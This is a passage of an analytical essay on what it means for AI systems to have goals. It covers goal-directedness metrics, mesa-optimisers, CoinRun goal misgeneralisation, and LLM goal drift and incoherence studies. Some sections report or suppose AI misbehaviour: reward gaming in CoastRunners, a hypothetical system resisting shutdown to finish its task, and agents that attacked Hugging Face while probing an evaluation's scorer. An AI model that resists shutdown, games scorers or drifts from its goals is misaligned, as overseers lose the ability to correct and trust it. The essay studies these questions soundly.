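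| Probability of pressing the useful button | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.29 |

For the second row, the sum is −0.25 − 0.69 + 1.39 = 0.45. The top score is ln 4, because an agent that always opens the door is four times as likely to press the useful button as one that presses at random. An agent that presses the useful button 70 per cent of the time scores only about a third as much. The score therefore measures how much evidence the behaviour gives of a goal. A perfect agent that made ten such choices in a row would score ten times as high, though we would not normally say that its desire to open the door was ten times as strong.

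The agent in the last row never opens the door, yet it scores higher than one that presses at random, because consistently not pressing the useful button is some evidence that it is avoiding the door. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that does as badly as possible can score as highly as one that does as well as possible. They suggest optionally giving the score a minus sign in such cases.

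The measure has some desirable properties. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. So an observer can look for evidence of such a system's goal for next week in how it influences what happens tomorrow.

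They tried the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where an agent crosses from one corner to another beside a cliff and wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As expected, the score fell when they made the agent act at random more often. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to up to four squares along each of two edges. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal square and so looked like an agent whose only goal was that square.

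The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The formula doesn't exclude Nagel's marble either. If we count the direction in which the marble rolls as its decision, the goal of being at the bottom of the bowl predicts every decision perfectly. A follower of Dennett could say that the goal adds nothing because physics already predicts the marble's motion. That seems right, but the formula compares the goal with random guessing, not with physics. Earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others comes closer to Dennett here, because it estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a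 device".

### Goals as sensitivity to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to argue that we can't identify agents just by looking at what they do, since a rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve could.

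They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 instead, the two figures swap, and a mouse seeking cheese will learn to go left. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to discover it. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has set off, the mouse can't adapt.

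With enough experiments like this, Kenton and colleagues can work out which variables in a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve, without assuming that the system contains an agent. Their method also doesn't count the marble as an agent, because it would keep rolling downhill whatever the consequences.

The definition excludes the thermostat as well as the marble. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. The definition also excludes the torpedo, which would turn steadily away from the ship if someone reversed the connections to its rudder. The torpedo responds to changes in where the ship is, but not to changes in what its own rudder does. Kenton and colleagues say that one may read their definition as an elaboration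 of the cybernetic one, but the two disagree on these cases.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat is an agent when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy no longer changes once training is over, so the policy by itself is generally not an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

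It is less clear whether a language model qualifies. Its network also stays fixed after training, but the model responds to the instructions a user gives it. If a user explains that the effects of two commands have been swapped, a competent model will usually swap the commands it issues. This looks like the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require, even though it happens without retraining.

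### Goals inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues think that whether a system has a goal depends on its internal structure. They use "purpose" for what someone or something has optimised a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would keep the water in, but no goal, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

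Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly by an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches for network settings that do well at a task. The resulting network usually is not. For example, a network that recognises images has the purpose of making few errors, but it generally does not search for anything. Training could, however, produce a network that predicts the results of different plans and picks the one it scores highest. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta". Its objective is whatever happened to work well in training, rather than one that somebody wrote.

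Suppose researchers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors will behave identically to one whose goal is to reach red things. In a new maze with a blue door and some other red objects, the agent might go to the door or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. Researchers call the second result goal misgeneralisation. Measuring behaviour during training cannot distinguish the two agents, because both goals predict that behaviour equally well. Hubinger and colleagues would say that there is still a fact about which goal the agent has, and that it is determined by the objective the agent uses when it searches.

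They apply the same distinction to living things. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules of thumb that natural selection has favoured, without "trying" to achieve anything. Humans do search for ways to reach their goals, but those goals don't usually include spreading their genes, as people show when they decide not to have children. On this view a plant's growth has a purpose but no goal, whereas Mayr thought a growing tadpole had a goal simply because a program guided it.

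This definition is demanding. It excludes the torpedo, which compares its heading with a target but does not consider alternatives. It would also exclude a network that matched a planner's results using a very large number of learned rules of thumb, even though people affected by it might not notice the difference. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Okasha's suggestion about biology is easier to satisfy because it does not require a search.

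### Whether language models try as hard as they can

A low score on the entropy measure can mean that a system isn't pursuing a goal or that it is pursuing the goal badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a goal that someone has given it. Their formula is

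GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of two blocks. Towers made at random average 15 centimetres. The model measures blocks well enough to average 17, but its towers average 16, so its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly could still score 1 if it made the best possible use of its measurements. In this sense, the patient with purpose tremor might be fully goal-directed when he spills his water, because he does as well as his condition allows.

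Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and test the model on each part separately to find out what it can do. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent, so measuring several times gave a more accurate estimate. The models had to build the tallest tower they could. They also had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them.

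Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built the towers without doing so. The highest-scoring models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

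The scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, and the ranking mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower of 15 blocks, except for the Gemini models. This is some evidence that the scores measure a stable trait. The researchers would still like to see hundreds of tasks in many settings, because stacking blocks is a narrow basis for a general claim. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions.

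The trait itself is harder to identify. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task takes less goal-directedness than a large one, so a model's performance on the parts shows its actual ability. This assumption is plausible and fits their results. But they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they acknowledge that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops taking measurements early could be pursuing brevity very effectively. If so, its low score shows that it does not fully share the user's goal, but not that it lacks goals.

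Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) test something like persistence, Nagel's other mark of a goal-directed system, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal at the start of a long task and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the record of the task got longer, which suggests that an agent can look persistent partly because it is copying its earlier behaviour.

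### Looking for the goal inside a language model

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals, so it is hard to infer either from behaviour alone. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may not want it, or may think it is somewhere else. With animals we can usually guess the goal, because most of them want to eat, escape, fight or mate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we have no similar list of likely goals for language models. Bellot and colleagues derive mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, even assuming that it acts on a model of the world. These difficulties are good reasons to examine a system's internal workings.

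A group called Project Telos did so with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. The model had to navigate to a goal square, one step at a time, on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. It received the whole map as text, so it never had to explore or remember anything.

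The model's steps became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Turning or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through the door every time. But in grids with a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having. If that is right, the model had something like a second goal that nobody had given it for this task, although a habit would explain the detours equally well.

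Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the language model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. On large grids, the probes usually missed the exact positions of the agent and the goal, but by less than two squares on average. The researchers treat the reconstructed map as a rough picture of what the model believes. About 58 per cent of the model's mistaken steps would have been correct if this map had been accurate, so many of its failures may come from false beliefs rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

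This result is suggestive, but weaker than it sounds. In an open part of a grid, two of the four possible steps often lead towards the goal, so some mistaken steps would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The true map also accounts for more of the model's steps (about 87 per cent) than the reconstructed one (82.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to making the probe name a single square for the goal when the model's representation is imprecise. When they allowed several candidate squares, the reconstructed maps did better than the true one, but allowing more candidates also makes a match easier.

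Other probes predicted the model's next steps from its internal activity. The best of them predicted the next step correctly 66 per cent of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned about its move, and 41.5 per cent using activity from before, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Activity from before the reasoning was more informative about the next five steps together. A probe using it got all five right 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity seems to contain a rough plan before it reasons, and afterwards to represent mainly the next move.

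A probe can find information that the model never uses. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related point using Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason for which someone did it. The second kind must be a cause of the action. To show that an inner state is a goal of this sort, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

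*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes such tests by intervention to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about it. A thermostat passes an easy version of this test, because turning its dial changes the temperature it maintains. The equivalent test for a language model would be to alter whatever represents the goal square and check that the model then moves towards the new square.

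Arghal and colleagues tried something similar. They recorded the model's activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, then copied it into a run on the original grid. Copying it into one layer, at the points in the text where their probes had found the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they copied the activity into all the layers at once, either where the model was reading the grid or just before it answered. But changing every layer where the model reads the grid is rather like showing it a different grid. They accept that they have not established a causal link between the decoded map and the model's behavior.

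### Whether goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internal states. On this view, a measurement shows only how well the system fits the framework used to describe it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise the entropy measure. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Since no strategy gets it any cheese, all strategies are equally good, and wandering about is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. They conclude that the definition, unless properly qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. This seems to be a misreading. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse a score of zero in this case, which means that its behaviour is no evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the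 zero but reply that it is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. Every behaviour does get the same score, but that score still means there is no evidence of a goal.

Their objection about precision is much better. Suppose a mouse reliably goes to the cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always describe a goal more specifically, and the mouse's behaviour so far will fit many of these descriptions equally well. The cliff experiment is a small example, since an agent pursuing a broad goal perfectly appeared to have a narrower one.

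A third argument is that real agents affect one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The calculations quickly become too long to carry out. But this shows only that goals are hard to measure when agents interact, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

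They do not think looking inside the system solves the problem. Two systems could pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms, so they may share no internal sign of it. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a probe to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals. This conclusion is too strong, because a network that sorts points into two groups, like the image recogniser that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, has a purpose but no goal. The probe also looked for a pattern shared by the weights of many separate networks, whereas Project Telos looked for representations in the activity of a single network.

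Rajcic and Søgaard add that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese as such. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells track their progress through a task, and suggest that an animal can act in a goal-directed way without representing its goal. These cases count against Hubinger and colleagues, who require an explicit objective, but much less against Kenton and colleagues, who require only that the animal would adapt.

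*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. It argues that every property we might require of an agent depends on an arbitrary choice, such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. We have to choose a boundary before we can ask whether the system is an agent, and there are usually several reasonable options. As we saw, Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with its designers.

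A defender of measurement can accept that we have to make a choice but deny that this makes the result subjective. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to another car, but once we have chosen, there is a right answer. Similarly, once we count pressing a button as the decision and the door's opening as the outcome, an agent that presses the useful button 70 per cent of the time scores 0.45, whoever does the calculation. Some choices are also better than others because they let us predict more.

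The defender can answer the objection about precision by running more experiments. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese or yellow things, we can offer it a yellow sponge. No finite number of experiments will rule out every alternative, but the same is true of any scientific hypothesis. There is also some mathematical support for inferring a system's internals from its behavior. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that we can extract a model of the world from the policy of any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals, and that this model must become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. If so, at least some of what we attribute to a capable agent is really there, though the result concerns its model of the world rather than its goals.

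Rajcic and Søgaard allow that these measures may be useful despite their problems, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in appropriate settings. They would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. But people have to choose which simulations to run, and they can't observe every situation in advance. They still need a way to predict what a system is likely to do in situations they haven't simulated, and attributing a goal to it is one way to do that.

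Attributing goals depends on an observer, but that does not make it arbitrary. Someone who says that the agent in the maze wants to reach doors is making a prediction, which is wrong if the agent walks past a blue door to a red box. The objection about precision is more worrying for safety than for philosophy, because two goals can fit every test so far and lead to different behavior only in untested conditions, which are the ones researchers wanted to know about.

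## Whether feedback and programs capture the goals that worry alignment researchers

To be useful for safety, an account of purpose needs to identify the goal a system will pursue when conditions change. Four cases can test the two mechanistic accounts: a thermostat, a torpedo that homes on sound, a game-playing agent whose goal misgeneralised, and a language-model agent on a long task. For each case, we can ask what goal the system gets from feedback, what goal it gets from its program or history of selection, whether the two are the same, and whether either lets us predict what the system does in new conditions.

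### Thermostats and torpedoes

A thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects the temperature of its own sensor towards 20 degrees. Manufacturers keep copying the design because it holds rooms at the temperature people choose, so its history suggests that its goal is to control the temperature of the room. The sensor and the room are normally about the same temperature, but if someone puts a lit candle under the thermostat, the heating stays off and the room gets cold.

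The torpedo fails in a similar way. Engineers designed it to sink ships, but it steers towards noise, so a ship can draw it away by towing a louder noisemaker. Anyone who knows what the sensors respond to can predict both failures. We need the history to call them failures, because a torpedo that hits the noisemaker has reduced its error to zero.

Engineers choose the sensors of thermostats and torpedoes, so they have a fairly good idea of what will fool those devices, but nobody chooses in the same way which features of the environment a trained agent will respond to.

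### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A computer generated the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few of them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

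The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so counting coins is a poor way to find out whether an agent is looking for them.

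Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent, which had been rewarded for getting the coin, was heading for the end wall or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through. The training method uses an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming and so guides changes to the actor. Unlike the actor, the critic seemed to favour the wall. It gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

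In a simpler grid world, the researchers calculated the probability that a policy's behaviour came from a goal-seeking agent rather than a "device" following fixed rules. A policy that reliably went to the goal's former location scored 0.9999, while one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere scored about 0.07. This supports the claim that the CoinRun agent had a wrong goal and was not merely broken.

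Varying the training levels helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of them, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original result, found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why. A level gives no training signal against a substitute goal if the best way to pursue that goal there is also the best way to pursue the true one.

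Other researchers have tried to help the agent after the change. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without rewards, and went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help. These methods address the problem in a game where people already know the right answer. Varying the training levels in the right way is harder if nobody has thought of the substitute goal.

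### Which error is the agent reducing?

Suppose a level is 12 steps long and the coin is at the end during training. The agent's distance from the coin and its distance from the end both fall from 12 to 0, so we can't tell from feedback alone which error the agent is reducing. If we move the coin to step 5 and the agent jumps over it, its distance from the end still falls to 0, but its distance from the coin falls nearly to 0 and then climbs to 7. We can then tell that the agent was not correcting towards the coin.

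Rosenblueth and colleagues could say that this is their method, since they identified the goal of a light-seeking machine by moving the lamp. That is a good reply, but it means an observer can use feedback to identify the goal only after thinking of the alternatives and separating them. The permeable-wall test is also awkward for their definition, because an agent that keeps moving right has a direction but no final condition. Such an agent is more like a ship on a fixed compass bearing than a torpedo closing on a target.

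On the selected-effects account, the agent's training history determines that its behaviour is for getting coins, even before anyone moves the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, but the reward came from the coin, and reaching the end without it would have earned nothing. An agent that runs past a coin is therefore malfunctioning. This describes well what went wrong, but anyone who used it to predict the agent's behaviour would have been mistaken.

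Mayr's program account differs from the selected-effects account here because it explains the agent's behaviour by what controls the agent now. That control lies in its network, which apparently makes it move right. Perdeck's young starlings are similar, since they had inherited a direction that no longer led to their ancestors' winter quarters. What a behaviour is for can therefore differ from what produces it in animals as well as in machines.

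A defender of the historical account may say that the history includes the coin's position as well as the reward. Someone who knew the coin was always on the right could have foreseen that the agent might learn to go right. But the agent might equally have learned to go to the coin, and to predict which, we would need some theory of what agents learn most easily as well as the history.

Brown and Young (2026) try to supply such a theory in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, most of them on one object first and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, letting it choose between the two. From some of an agent's choices, they predicted which object it would choose more often in the other pairs, and were right 89.73 per cent of the time. The agents'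 preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in their training required this.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. The most recently rewarded goal is therefore an unreliable guide to the goal an agent has learned. But the results do not yet give a general rule. One of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained to reach a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it went by colour. Training history can help predict a learned goal, but the predictions may depend heavily on the type of agent and the objects involved.

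### How far training resembles natural selection

Like Hubinger and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues compare training with human evolution. They suggest that people came to care more about things like food than about spreading their genes because reproductive success is rare and slow to arrive, whereas food is available every day and usually helps people reproduce. Similarly, the CoinRun agent gets a reward only when it reaches the coin, but it can move right at almost every step.

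The two processes are also alike in that neither acts on goals directly. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* argues that we should expect an AI to have motivations that produce the behaviour its training reinforces. Quite different motivations can produce that behaviour equally well. For example, an AI might behave well because it cares about its users or because it wants the reward, and training could reinforce either motivation.

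The most basic difference for the selected-effects account, however, is that natural selection works on many organisms that copy their genes, whereas training of the kind used for CoinRun repeatedly adjusts a single network. Millikan's definition of function requires a history of copying, so it does not obviously apply to such training. One could say that each version of the network is a slightly altered copy of the one before, and keeps what earned reward. This is reasonable, but it would make training more like forming a habit than like the evolution of a species. Brown and Young take their inspiration from a psychological theory of how animals learn associations.

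Mutations also arise whether or not they are useful, while a training algorithm estimates which small changes would increase the reward and makes those. A developer chose the CoinRun agent's reward, and the agent's behaviour departed from what that developer intended. If Mayr is right that nobody set the warbler's program, the warbler has no designer whose intention it could depart from, and neither does a person who decides not to have children.

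The most important difference for prediction is that an agent may think. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Redwood Research post, acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how reflection and deliberation can change an AI's motivations. An agent that reasons about its situation could adopt an aim that none of its earlier behaviour had served. Its history of rewards would then explain the aim less well than it explained the agent's ability to reason.

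### A goal given in words

People usually give a language-model agent its goal in a sentence. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), for example, agents traded stocks in a simulation with the goal of maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund. This involves feedback, since an agent can see how its trades turn out and change its plans. But "maximise profits" does not specify a state in which the gap between result and goal would be zero. The 1943 definition works better for a task such as making a program pass a set of tests, where the number of failures can reach zero.

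The agent's training history does not supply the fund's goal either, because the fund may never have appeared in training. Training gave the model something more like one of Mayr's open programs, such as the gosling's. A language model acquires a readiness to pursue goals that people describe, and the particular goal comes from the description. Mayr's account therefore fits better than one might expect, but most of what we want to know is in the description and in how the model understands it.

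*Inherited Goal Drift* found that recent agents kept to their goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from a record in which weaker agents had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct it. This suggests that the original instruction is not a fixed setting like a thermostat's, because the model also reads the record of what has happened so far, and that record can change what it does next. A model's tendency to rank instructions in the intended order was also not a good predictor of whether it would resist drifting.

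The four cases compare as follows.

| Case | Goal by feedback | Goal by program or selection | The same goal? | Which goal predicts behaviour in new conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Its sensor at the set temperature | The room at the set temperature | Normally | The feedback goal |
| Torpedo | The source of the noise | An enemy ship | Unless there is a decoy | The feedback goal |
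| CoinRun agent | The coin or the end of the level, until a test separates them | By selection, the coin; by program, apparently moving right | Only in training | Moving right, once tests have revealed it |
| Language-model agent | Whatever result it checks and corrects, such as passing tests | Whatever training rewarded, including following instructions | Often unclear | Often the written goal, but less reliably after drift |

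We can predict what a thermostat or a torpedo will do better from its feedback than from its history, because we know which signal it uses. For a trained agent, we would first have to find that signal, which is most of the difficulty in predicting its behavior.

### Wiener's warning

One can still argue that the mechanistic accounts cover everything needed for a warning about AI. Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 definition, gave such a warning long before agents like these existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Draughts programs that adjusted their strategy to fit the games they had won could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

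His argument has roughly four steps.

1. Learning machines can adopt strategies that their designers do not foresee or understand.
2. They can also act faster than people can follow.
3. People control a machine by feedback, so they can correct it only if they find out in time what it is doing.
4. If they cannot intervene in time, they must make sure beforehand that the machine has the purpose they want.

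The third step applies the 1943 analysis to the people in charge. Wiener compares them with a patient who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, an off switch does not help people who learn too late that they needed to use it.

Wiener imagines a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum productivity, until the owner is bankrupt and surrounded by bottles he cannot sell. He also imagines a machine that learns strategy from war games and wins on points, even though the nation does not survive. In both examples, the machine only has to steer effectively towards a result that differs from what people wanted, without needing to understand anything or have a good of its own.

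The racing game CoastRunners provided a real, small-scale example. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for its score, assuming this would teach it to win races. But the game also gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found it could score highly without finishing. The mechanistic accounts agree on the agent's goal here, because training selected for a high score and the agent went on pursuing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of error goal misspecification, because the goal people gave the system was a poor substitute for the one they had in mind.

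CoinRun is a different problem, since the researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted and the agent still ran past the coin. A machine therefore need not have the purpose people try to give it, although Wiener's phrase "the purpose put into the machine" suggests that it will. His argument still holds with a small change, because what matters is the result the machine steers towards, however it came to do so. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes, whereas an incapable agent only has accidents. But Wiener's advice becomes harder to follow, because developers can be quite sure of the reward they chose and still not know what goal the agent will end up with.

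This seems too hasty as an explanation of *how* a system will pursue a goal, but it is hard to fault as a reason for caution.

### Planning and subgoals

Feedback does not easily explain actions that lead away from a goal before they lead towards it. To get past a locked door, for example, Arghal and colleagues' model first had to fetch a key. A system that only reduced its distance from the goal would have stayed at the door. One can add a second feedback loop that reduces the distance from the key, but one must then explain why the key became a target.

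Past reward sometimes explains why an agent pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent had to look for keys to earn more reward. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A means had become something like an end, and the history of selection explains this well. Arike and colleagues describe a similar change in language models, where an agent pursues another goal as a means and then departs from its original goal. They count this as goal drift.

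History is less helpful when a system works out a new subgoal for itself. Alignment researchers worry, for example, that a system might prevent people from switching it off because it could not finish its task once off. It could do this without ever having been rewarded for resisting, as long as it predicted the effect of being off and chose its actions accordingly.

OpenAI's agents may have pursued a subgoal of this general kind in July 2026, when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Understanding a scorer is normally useful only as a means to something else, such as a better score, so the finding fits an explanation in terms of means and ends.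 It is not decisive, because training that rewards high scores could also produce a general habit of investigating whatever does the scoring.

These cases show a gap in the 1943 and 1961 accounts, but not in mechanistic explanation as such. A chess program compares possible moves by their predicted results, and ordinary causes explain every step of the comparison. To cover planning, a mechanistic account must add a model of what would happen and a way of choosing between the results. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser does this, but it excludes the torpedo.

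### Whether capable systems fail by pursuing goals at all

All of this assumes that an AI system that goes wrong does so in a consistent direction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questions this, pointing out that people are among the cleverest creatures and are also "a hot mess" of changing and conflicting aims, so a very intelligent AI might be one too. On this view, the thermostat is a misleading model of a dangerous machine because, as a commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes, his scheme treats a thermostat as extremely coherent but not at all intelligent.

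Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this idea into a measurement by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose one torpedo always passes 10 metres to the left of its target, while another passes 10 metres to the left or right equally often. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first torpedo's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance because its misses average out to zero. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first torpedo and 1 for the second.

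They gave language models the same science questions, programming tasks and safety questions many times, usually at least 30 times each. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

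The results for model size were mixed. Within one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

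Critics think this goes too far. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the paper switches between a technical and an ordinary sense of "incoherence". A model that almost never errs can be highly incoherent in the technical sense if variance accounts for most of its few errors, but nobody would ordinarily call it incoherent. Replying to the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another reply defended the main finding about longer tasks and argued that such measurements are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion.

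The measure is also an imperfect guide to goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a science question every time probably has a false belief rather than a bad goal, but its error is all bias. A torpedo that keeps swinging 10 degrees to either side of a ship has an average error of zero, so its error is all variance, even though it never stops correcting towards the ship. High variance is therefore evidence against the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but a system that pursues the right goal badly can also have high variance.

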